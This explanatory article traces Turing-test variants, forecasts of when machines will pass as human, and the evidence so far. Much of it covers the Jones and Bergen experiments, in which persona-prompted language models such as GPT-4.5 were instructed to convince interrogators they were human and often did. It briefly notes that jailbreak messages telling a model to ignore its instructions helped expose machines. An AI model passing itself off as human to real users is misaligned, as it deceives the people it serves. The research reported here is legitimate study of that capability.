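# When machines could pass as human in conversation and in physical tasks: the forecasts and the evidence for decades or centuries

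## What would count as passing for human, and why does the date depend on it?

In a Turing test, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first version in 1950, and the name now covers many contests, from five-minute conversations to proposed tests that would last a lifetime. Other tests are physical, such as whether a robot could walk into an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and do what almost any adult could do there. Estimates of when machines will pass these tests range from "they already have" to several centuries from now. Much of that spread arises because forecasters use the same name for different tests, so the tests need to be defined before the dates can be compared.

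### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game played by a man, a woman and an interrogator, with no machine involved. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions to work out which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, but the man can make the same claims she makes to prove who she is. Their answers arrive by teleprinter, a typewriter that sends text over a wire, so that their voices don't identify them.

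Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether the interrogator will now go wrong as often as in the game between the man and the woman. The machine therefore needs to do only as well as a person does at a similar pretence. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited Turing's papers, stresses in his introduction to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that the man-woman game is part of the scoring. If the man fools interrogators in three games out of ten, a machine that does the same has passed, even though the interrogators were right most of the time.

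Turing did not fully specify the rest of the set-up. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four different line-ups in Turing's paper (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and points out that Turing never said how many interrogators a sound result would need. The number matters because a small contest gives an imprecise result. If thirty interrogators play one round each and nine go wrong, the error rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to about 48%. A contest of this size can therefore barely distinguish a machine that fools one interrogator in six from one that leaves every interrogator guessing at random.

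Turing deliberately left the body out of his test. He wanted a "fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, even if chemists learned to make it. The interrogator therefore cannot see, touch or hear the players. They may brag about their strength, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration, so a machine could pass for human without being able to do physical work. Later in the paper, when Turing imagines educating a machine like a child, he remarks that it would have no legs and so could not go out and fill the coal scuttle. This did not trouble him much, since Helen Keller had been educated despite being deaf and blind.

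René Descartes expected conversation to be harder for machines than physical imitation. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes, he imagines machines that resemble our bodies and copy our actions as closely as possible, but says we could still tell them from humans because they could never use words as we do.

### Half a century, or at least a whole one

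Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers could be programmed to play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The 70% is the interrogator's success rate, not Turing's confidence in his forecast. He was predicting a machine that would fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if the interrogator simply guessed.

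In support, he guessed that the game needed about a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits, enough for the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". This arithmetic is more a sanity check than a derivation, and he admitted he had no very convincing positive arguments. He also thought a quicker method was desirable and suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it.

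Less than two years later, Turing gave a very different estimate of at least 100 years. He gave it in a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, which the BBC broadcast in January 1952. In the version of the test in Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, a jury replaces the lone interrogator. Each jury judges quite a number of times, sometimes facing a real man, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury. Turing gave his estimate when asked about a machine that would stand a chance with "no questions barred", in Newman's phrase. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot describes the exchange in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

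The first forecast points to about 2000 and the second to 2052 or later. October 2026 falls almost exactly between them.

The two answers are compatible because they concern different tests. In the 1950 test, one average questioner has five minutes, and the machine does well enough if three verdicts in ten are wrong. Five minutes of typing leaves room for perhaps a dozen exchanges. In the 1952 test, a jury judges many rounds, so its members could in principle learn what gives machines away. According to Proudfoot's article, Turing also told the panel that the judges could ask anything, and that their questions need not really be questions, any more than they are in a law court. That sounds much more like cross-examination than small talk. However, Turing wanted no experts on machines in the jury.

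Newman's phrase cannot explain the extra half-century by itself, because the 1950 rules did not forbid any questions either. The time limit and the pass mark must account for most of it. Nerves may also have played a part. A BBC producer who met Turing in 1950 suspected that a poor reception for the paper was making him "excessively cautious". But Turing need not have changed his mind, since he could have expected a machine to pass the easy version around 2000 and the hard version only after 2050.

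People still disagree about which of the two counts as "the" Turing test. BBVA OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* dates the first pass to a 2014 experiment at the Royal Society, where the winning program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy named Eugene Goostman. Proudfoot says the program did not pass. Much of this disagreement is about whether judges being wrong three times in ten was a pass mark or only Turing's guess about how well machines would do by the end of the twentieth century.

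Gonçalves argues, more radically, that nobody has ever run a practical Turing test, because a valid machine must not have been specially prepared for the game. Turing's dislike of cheating by building in the intended behaviour beforehand gives this view some support. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, and in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks". Gonçalves's rule would disqualify any program whose makers had tuned it to seem human, so a forecaster who adopts it should give a later date than one who does not.

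### A ladder of tests

The tests that matter for dating differ in who judges, for how long, and what the machine has to do.

| Test | Who judges | For how long | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | Ordinary people, by text | About five minutes | An agreed rate of wrong verdicts: 30% if one borrows Turing's forecast, 50% if judges must do no better than chance |
| Long adversarial test | Informed questioners trying to expose the machine | Hours | The questioners still cannot reliably pick it out |
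| Voice or video test | Either kind of judge, over a call | Minutes or hours | The same marks, with voice, timing and perhaps a face as extra evidence |
| Total Turing test | Anyone who deals with the machine | A lifetime | Nobody can tell it from a person by anything it says or does |
| Coffee test | An unconnected householder | As long as the job takes | The robot makes coffee in a kitchen it has never seen |

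The short test is practical for researchers to run many times, as Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, have done. The long adversarial test is much rarer. Its best-known rules, which call for interviews lasting hours, come from a 2002 wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor.

The length of the conversation alone makes a large difference. Suppose a machine gives itself away in 2% of exchanges, independently each time. It gets through ten exchanges undetected about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power), but through two hundred less than 2% of the time. Real slips are not independent, and a skilled questioner makes detection more likely by looking for them. A good score in a five-minute test is therefore weak evidence that a machine could pass for a whole afternoon.

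How hard a text test can get is disputed. In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, the cognitive scientist Robert French argues that only something with a human life and an essentially human body could pass a rigorous version. He sees this as a flaw in the test, because a standard that only a near-human could meet is no use for measuring machine intelligence. Turing excluded the body from the test, but in French's view the questions can still test for the experience of having one.

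Turing excluded voice and video from his test, so he left no rules for them. The obvious version keeps the judges and scoring of a text test but replaces typing with a call. The machine then has to get intonation and pauses right and cope with interruptions. On video, it also has to make sense of what the other person shows it. In *The Annotation Game*, a line-by-line commentary on Turing's paper, Harnad (2008) suggests that a pen-pal who could never comment on the family photographs sent with letters would be exposed as a machine. He adds that a machine able to look at the photographs would already be more than the bare computer Turing had in mind.

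The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also proposed the next rung, the total Turing test. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, observes that people can do far more than type, since they also recognise, handle and describe real objects. To pass his test, a robot must do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that a person cannot distinguish from how real people do it. Its appearance does not count, so it may be made of visible metal, but its behaviour must give no clue that it is a machine. It does not have to play grandmaster chess, because the standard is what people in general can do.

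To pass Harnad's test, a machine must perform so much like a human that nobody could tell the difference "for a lifetime". Taken literally, this means a trial that began this year would not end until about 2100. Harnad rejects the weaker standard of fooling people about half the time, which he compares to an opinion poll.

Harnad also added the body because he doubted, in 1991, that a machine could pass even the typed test without the capacities of a robot. Its words would connect only to other words, as in a dictionary where every definition leads to another definition. He found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects it knew only from "hearsay". Language models, which learn mostly from text, have since made that expectation much harder to defend, at least for conversations of ordinary length. *Language Writ Large* (2024), written with those models in view, still requires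 total capacity, either verbal alone or verbal and physical together. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the whirlwind*, found Harnad's reasons for adding the body unconvincing and in conflict with Harnad's own claim that behaviour gives no evidence of a mind. That dispute is about what passing would prove, so a forecaster can use the total Turing test as a standard without settling it.

Researchers have also devised smaller tests for machines with bodies. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) proposes a nonverbal Turing test. *AI or Human?* (2025) reports a spoken one with a robot that moves around, perceives people and objects, talks and handles things. Its discussion of teleoperation (a person steering the robot remotely) suggests comparing a person and a program in control of the same robot. The judge would have to decide which was in control, and the robot's appearance wouldn't help.

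The coffee test began as a prediction of failure. In an interview that ABC News carried as *Three Minutes With Steve Wozniak*, the Apple co-founder said that we would never see a robot make a cup of coffee, because a person spends ten or twenty years learning everything that goes into it. A contributor to a project on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with the general range of human abilities) then turned the remark into a test procedure, which appears in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. A robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It has to ring the bell or knock, explain itself to whoever answers, enter once invited, and make the coffee. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with it. *Can Claude Teach Me to Make Coffee*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of about seven minutes for an experienced person in an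 unfamiliar house.

The task is hard because the house is unfamiliar. A robot that makes perfect coffee in its own laboratory, where the mugs are always in the same place, has not shown transfer, which is the ability to handle objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data.

Some of these tests constrain each other's dates. A machine that can survive hours of hostile questioning can presumably survive five minutes with a stranger, so the long test should not get an earlier date than the short one. The total Turing test includes all the others, so it has to come last or tie for last. The coffee test has no fixed place relative to the conversational tests, because a robot could pass it while barely able to converse, and a machine with no hands would fail it however well it conversed.

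### Imitation and competence

Imitation succeeds when people mistake the machine for a person, while competence means doing the task as well as a person does. A machine can achieve either without the other.

To pass for human, a machine may have to perform worse than it can. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the answer given is 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes, because its accuracy would otherwise give it away. Copeland writes in his introduction to the paper that success in the game is arguably enough to show thinking, but failure does not show its absence, since a thinking machine might be recognizably different from a person. Goostman illustrates the opposite case. Its character is a thirteen-year-old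 working in a foreign language, which excuses gaps in its knowledge and lowers the competence that judges expect.

Harnad finds two separate questions in Turing: whether a machine can do the same things as a person, and whether anything about the way it does them reveals that it is a machine. He complains that readers confuse the two.

For physical work, most people care more about whether a machine can do the job than whether it could be mistaken for a person. A household robot with three arms and wheels could clear a table quickly and well without looking human. In its account of the coffee test, the Foresight Institute objects to tests that require a machine to fool a judge as well as show basic intelligence. The institute's *Robo Habilis* describes a broader proposal from 2005, in which the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with a test of the jobs people do for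 a living. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a similar test for computer work. The machine is trained for a job, such as call-centre operator, then takes calls with continuing feedback, and passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

Which standard is harder depends on the task. Fooling a stranger for five minutes is much easier than doing a skilled job in a call centre for a year. In a kitchen, passing as human is probably harder than doing the job, because making coffee doesn't require moving exactly like a person. A date for "human-level" robots means little unless the forecaster says which standard applies.

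### Reading a forecast date

Feasibility is when something can first be done, and deployment is when it is in common use. Turing's 1950 prediction was about feasibility. He wrote that it would be "possible to programme computers" to play the game this well. In the same passage he made a forecast about society, that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Either forecast could have come true without the other.

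The gap between feasibility and deployment should be wider for robots than for conversation. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but every robot has to be built, and someone has to buy it, repair it and be willing to have it near children. A machine may also work before it works reliably. Making one cup of coffee in one stranger's house would be a first success, but *Robo Habilis* sets a much harder test, making coffee in any randomly chosen home. Two people who forecast "robots that can do housework" for 2030 and 2050 may disagree only about whether the phrase means a first success, reliable performance or deployment.

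Most modern forecasts report a median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. Turing gave "about fifty years" without a probability and "at least 100" as a minimum, so neither figure is a median.

A hypothetical forecaster might give the coffee test a 10% chance of being passed by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. Her median is 2035, but reporting that she "expects it in 2035" would be wrong. She thinks it equally likely to happen after that year, and her range runs from seven years before the median to thirty-five years after it. Such forecasts are often lopsided in this way because the event cannot happen before today but could happen decades later. If 2035 passes without a coffee-making robot, this alone does not show that she was wrong, because the event should come after the median in half of all well-judged forecasts.

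The wording of the question can also shift the date. Some questions ask when an event will happen, assuming it eventually does. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance it never happens, her overall 50% date is the one by which she would give the event a 62.5% chance under that assumption (0.5 divided by 0.8). That can be decades later than the date by which she would give it a 50% chance under the same assumption.

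A survey can report a median a few decades away even when some respondents expect machines to take centuries to pass as human. Suppose five researchers give 2029, 2031, 2040, 2090 and 2150 as their own medians. The group's median is 2040, and the average is 2068. If the most sceptical researcher changes her answer from 2150 to 2500, the average rises by seventy years, but the group's median stays at 2040. Only the range of answers around the median shows that some respondents expect a much later date.

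## Have machines already passed for human in short text conversations?

A machine has already passed for human in short text conversations. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side, then say which was the person. The interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 is a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and so can write the next reply in a conversation. Jones and Bergen released these results as a preprint in March 2025. The peer-reviewed version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, adds an experiment with 15-minute chats.

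GPT-4.5 passed about 25 years after the date Turing guessed, though against a tougher standard than his. It needed detailed instructions on what sort of person to imitate. In other experiments, with different rules and older or smaller models, judges have identified the machine at least 90% of the time.

### From ELIZA to GPT-4

Researchers often use ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, as a deliberately weak comparison. It looks for keywords in the user's message and returns a scripted reply, like a psychotherapist who turns every statement into a question. If judges can't tell ELIZA from a person, the judges or the test design are probably at fault.

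At a 2014 Royal Society event, the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025). The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test, but Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues object in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025) that the organisers had mistaken Turing's forecast for a scoring rule.

Jones and Bergen began with two-party tests, in which an interrogator talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a person. In October 2023 they tested twelve chatbots built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and interrogators were right about the most convincing one only half the time. In a May 2024 follow-up, according to Temtsin and colleagues, interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of five-minute chats, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in only 67%.

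The 67% that people scored is the benchmark for the other results. GPT-4 was judged human more than half the time, but its 54% was 13 points below people's score in the same test. A two-party test is also open to bias, because an interrogator who calls everybody human gives every machine a perfect score. An interrogator who must choose between two partners can't do that, and can compare the machine's replies directly with a person's.

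### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the five-minute test with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, whose average age was 21. They then repeated it with 158 workers from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Their average age was 39. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness, whom the interrogator had to identify.

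Interrogators saw two chat windows on a split screen and sent the first message in each. Messages could run to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machines' messages according to length so that instant replies would not expose them. When time ran out, or earlier if they felt ready, interrogators said which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and explained their choice. They got no feedback between rounds. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had 8 messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

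Jones and Bergen preregistered their hypotheses, filing them before the study so that they could not later adjust them to fit the results. Their main hypothesis was that interrogators would do no better than chance against GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B when each model had a persona prompt.

A prompt is the text that tells a model how to behave. The persona prompt instructed the model to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. A minimal prompt told the model only that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. Both prompts also included the game's instructions, recent news, and things the human witnesses would know, such as which psychology courses were running. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona and the two models because they performed best in a trial of five prompts and seven models,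 so an arbitrary chatbot would probably do worse.

The table gives each machine's win rate, which is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it over the real person.

| Machine | Prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
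| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | None (fixed rules) | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The prompt probably accounts for most of the 52-point gap between GPT-4o, at 21%, and GPT-4.5 with a persona. Jones and Bergen included GPT-4o as a baseline and gave it only the minimal prompt. When GPT-4o had a persona, in the two-party format, interrogators had taken it for human 77% of the time. GPT-4.5's rate drops 37 points without the persona. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT model did significantly better than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

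### What the percentages mean

Every game has one person and one machine, and the interrogator must pick one of them as the human. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine half the time, so a machine that interrogators cannot tell from a person would be expected to win 50% of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73% (185 games), and the real people won the other 27% (69 games). Accounting only for sampling error, the 95% interval for GPT-4.5's win rate is roughly 67% to 78%, well above the 50% expected by chance.

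Turing's forecast corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA exceed that even with the minimal prompt. But ELIZA, a program from 1966, won 27% of its games against Prolific workers. A 30% threshold therefore does not separate machines very well, which is a good reason to prefer 50%.

The evidence that LLaMA passed is weaker than the evidence for GPT-4.5. Its 56% combines 65% from Prolific workers with 45% from undergraduates. The undergraduate figure is not significantly below 50%, but that doesn't show that students were unable to tell LLaMA from a human, because with 108 games the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better than the Prolific workers because they shared more with the human witnesses, who were fellow students and would know the campus lunch spots and current slang. Even so, the students judged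 GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, in more than two-thirds of games.

A machine that was strictly indistinguishable from people would score 50%, not 73%. An interrogator who knew about the 73% score could reverse every verdict and be right nearly three times in four. Discussing the earlier two-party study in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue that a machine should never beat people at seeming human, and that if one does, the experiment was badly run.

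That seems too strong. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and this idea can be wrong. People also differ in how human they seem in a chat window, so one real person might beat another most of the time, and a machine can beat the average person in the same way. Jones and Bergen concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

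### What gave the machines away

Most interrogators made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences (a game could fall into several categories). In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, such as the arithmetic and chess problems in Turing's sample dialogue.

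The popular questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen point out that the models' training text contains a lot about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so models can easily imitate such answers. Interrogators were right most often when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore them. Few people tried either, so it is unclear whether these tricks work or whether the better interrogators happened to use them.

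Interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts (27% of reasons), such as a typo or a casual phrase, followed by how the conversation flowed (23%). The more reliable clues were how directly a witness dealt with questions and what the witness didn't know. A witness who didn't know something any AI should know was usually a person. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the mistakes a human would make, and that this is not the problem-solving intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

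Some of the people who chose ELIZA as the human did so because they found it sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

### Were the chats too short?

Eight messages, about four from each side, give an interrogator little evidence. Two months before Jones and Bergen released their three-party results, Temtsin and colleagues reported a three-party test with no time limit, using GPT-4-Turbo and participants from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. The researchers excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments, following Turing's rule against expert judges. In 37 games, all but one of the interrogators identified the machine.

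The model and its prompt may explain more of the difference than the length of the conversations. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and it was prompted to answer in formal language, almost the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in San Diego. Rahimov and colleagues also describe a test of ChatGPT-4 over WhatsApp in which interrogators identified it in nine of ten games, although sessions lasted only about seven minutes. Ten games is a small sample, but the result suggests that interrogators did not need hours to identify models of that generation with the prompts they had.

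Jones and Bergen ran the 15-minute experiment to answer the objection. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, did not let them finish early, and analysed 396 games with a median of 22 messages per conversation. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Extra time may have helped the interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMA's win rate was 65% in the five-minute games and ELIZA's was 27%. Both were about ten points lower in the fifteen-minute games, although LLaMA's drop is small enough to be chance. The difference between GPT-4.5's 76% and GPT-5's 59% is weaker evidence, because the model changed along with the time limit. Even with fifteen minutes, interrogators did no better than guessing against LLaMA or GPT-5.

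### Were the judges trying?

Rahimov and colleagues doubt that Jones and Bergen's interrogators were trying hard. Participants earned no bonus for a correct verdict, took no quiz to check that they understood the rules, and switched between questioning and answering. Rahimov and colleagues also note that about a quarter of interrogators failed to recognize ELIZA as a machine, and think this shows a problem with the whole environment.

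Careless judging cannot explain GPT-4.5's score. Interrogators who guess at random pull every machine's score towards 50%, so they would have lowered GPT-4.5's 73%. Suppose that every attentive interrogator caught ELIZA and all of its wins came from random guessers. Then 46% of interrogators were guessing, because half of their guesses would produce ELIZA's 23%. To reach 73% overall, GPT-4.5 would have had to win about 93% of its games against the attentive interrogators. That assumption is surely too harsh on the interrogators. Guessing is a more serious worry for LLaMA with the undergraduates, where it could have hidden a modest disadvantage.

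Rahimov and colleagues built a strict test and compared it with an easy one. In the easy test, a participant chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always a machine. In the strict test, a questioner chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side. The two people had fixed roles and took a quiz first, and both received an extra 50 cents if the questioner correctly told the person from the machine. When the machine had a humanlike persona, accuracy rose from 44% in the easy test to 71% in the strict one. Without the persona, it rose from 68% to 93%.

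These results show that the rules matter, but they provide little evidence about the best models, because the machine was Llama 3.2 1B, roughly one four-hundredth the size of the LLaMA model that Jones and Bergen tested.

Each version had only about 30 or 40 games, and the strict one changed the time, the format and the pay together, so we can't tell which change helped. Even under the strict rules, this tiny model with its persona fooled 9 of 31 questioners, or 29%, almost exactly the rate in Turing's forecast.

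Another complaint is about the choice of judges. Under a proposal in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), a first round would identify the people best at spotting machines, and only they would then judge. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted judges' accuracy. But these judges were ordinary participants who reported their own knowledge and use, and Jones and Bergen suggest still trying expert interrogators, rewards and practice with feedback.

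### Did the persona do the work?

Temtsin and colleagues think Goostman's 13-year-old character strongly resembles the persona in the 2024 two-party study, a young person who used slang, made spelling errors and didn't take the game very seriously. Such a character gives a machine an excuse for short or evasive answers. On this view, whoever wrote the prompt deserves part of the credit when the machine passes.

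Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would fail trivially by saying it is an AI. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting for it. And tricks of style can only help a machine to a limited extent, because to reach 50% it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. They accept that the models' failure with the minimal prompt is significant, because it shows that the models could play a convincing person only when told what such a person would be like.

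That limitation may already be fading. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write its own prompt. The prompt described a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes inconsistent. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. The model's training data may have included accounts of the earlier experiments, so it may not have worked out this character on its own.

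They then ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026, expecting the model to fail because Finnish is less common in training data than English and people speak it quite differently from how they write it formally. In 36 games, the final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few games, judges who are right two-thirds of the time could still have produced this result. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the test was still short by number of exchanges, since judges asked only about five questions on average while also answering questions from another judge.

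Mistaken ideas about machines can also help them pass. The Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human author in 23 assessments, of which 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models, although the improvement fell just short of statistical significance.

### Harder targets than a stranger in a chat window

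A machine that only has to pass as human can choose a character that is easy to play. In *Who are you?* (2026), a program had to imitate one particular author. When it competed with the real author, interrogators chose the program in 7 of 20 rounds (35%). When it competed with a friend of the author who was also pretending to be the author, they chose the program in 7 of 10. Both samples are tiny, and the first result is consistent with guessing.

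Judges in group conversations have not reliably identified the machines either. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which everyone was both judge and respondent, and some models still passed as human. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) included conversation among the six tasks they put to 1,916 human judges in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*.

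In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly classified 84% of spoken dialogues between a human and a machine, a much higher share than the interrogators in San Diego got right by text. The same judges were right about only 70% or so of the dialogues between two humans, so some of their success at detecting machines came from being quick to suspect them.

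## When could a machine withstand hours of expert questioning?

In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts, was that a machine would withstand hours of expert questioning by 10 May 2029 (*When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?*, 2022). Traders on a rival site were less confident, perhaps partly because a machine that could pass might never take the test.

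### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

The best-known test of this kind is meant to settle a bet made in 2002, when Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Ray Kurzweil took the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

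Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the procedure:

1. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and the two of them choose the third member.
2. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.
3. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. All four try to seem human, and all four may invent a life story.
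4. Each judge calls each candidate human or machine. The machine has to fool at least two of the three judges.
5. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine's median rank has to equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two foils.

Kurzweil wins if a machine meets both voting conditions before the end of 2029. Otherwise Kapor wins.

One trial takes 24 hours of interviews, and a full session has at least three trials, for a minimum of 72 hours. The machine has three two-hour interviews in each trial and must stay convincing in at least two. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute chats had a median of 22 messages, and at that pace a two-hour interview would run to about 175 messages.

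Even a machine that the judges could not tell from the foils would often fail the ranking condition. If every ranking were equally likely, it would meet the condition in about 56% of trials (9 in 16). The published rules also leave open how the committee should combine the trials. If one good ranking in three trials were enough, the same machine would succeed about 92% of the time. If it had to do well in all three, it would succeed about 18% of the time. The committee's choice could matter more than a year or two of progress in AI.

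The rules don't require expert judges either. The committee appoints whomever it thinks best, but Kapor or his designee has a seat on it, so it will presumably choose three judges who will do more than make small talk.

### What each man argued

Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that human conversation draws on having a body. People know how things look, smell and feel, they act on their surroundings, and their emotions shape what they are able to think. Most of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words. Kapor concluded that it would not be in books, so a machine that learned by reading could never acquire it, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about it. He also pointed to AI's record in the 1980s, when investors backed "expert systems", programs meant to match human specialists by following rules, and many of the companies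 failed.

Kurzweil (2002) replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* that expert systems were the wrong comparison. He described human intelligence as mainly pattern recognition and expected future machines to copy the brain's methods. He accepted that most experience is not book learning, but thought machines would gain experience of their own through real or virtual bodies, dealing with people, and observing huge amounts of human interaction online. He also expected progress to accelerate, with the next thirty years bringing as much change as 140 years at the 2002 rate.

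Kurzweil conceded that a machine would also have to invent a human past, which is harder to defend than a real one, even for people. He therefore thought a machine would have to exceed human intelligence before it could pass for a human, and he bet that one would pass.

Neither Kapor nor Kurzweil foresaw how today's conversational machines would be built. Language models learn mostly from text, a route Kapor thought hopeless, and they were developed without first reverse-engineering the brain, a step Kurzweil expected. Kurzweil was right that pattern recognition would work better than hand-written rules.

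Kurzweil has not moved his date. When the organisers of the 2014 Royal Society event announced that Eugene Goostman had passed, he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In April 2026 he told a conference in San Francisco that artificial general intelligence would certainly arrive by 2029, according to 이 (2026) in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun (*2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려*).

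### Does a text test reveal the lack of a body?

Kapor's argument has a gap because the judges see only text. If some knowledge cannot be put into words, the human foils cannot type it either, so tacit knowledge helps a judge only if it changes what people type.

People also write a great deal about having a body. This may be why questions about human experiences did little to expose the models in Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, where GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games. Kapor underestimated how much a machine could learn from reading, at least for short conversations.

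Two hours would give a judge time for more follow-up questions. A judge could ask how the candidate gets out of a wet wetsuit alone, then which arm comes out first, what the other hand is doing, and what happens if the zip sticks halfway. Each answer has to fit the ones before it. A person can picture the scene or mime it, but a model has to keep the whole sequence physically consistent without having done it, and its training text is much less likely to answer the fifth follow-up question than the first.

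Robert French had already found a more systematic way to exploit tacit knowledge. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he proposed asking "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations that people form without noticing. He agreed with Turing that a machine able to pass the test would be intelligent, but disputed Turing's claim that such a machine was possible in the not-too-distant future.

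One kind of question uses priming. For example, people recognise "butter" as a real word slightly faster if they have just seen "bread". Another uses invented words. A judge might ask how well the name "Flugblogs" would suit a new breakfast cereal, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nobody has learned the answer, but the sound of the word sets off associations, and speakers of the same language share many of them.

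The judge first puts the questions to a sample of ordinary people and records the average results. In the test, the judge asks both candidates the same questions and picks as human the one whose answers are closer to the average. French thought a machine could match people's averages only if it had the same web of associations, and that it could acquire this only by living as people do. These questions are the basis for his view, in *Peeking Behind the Screen*, that a typed test can detect the lack of a human body.

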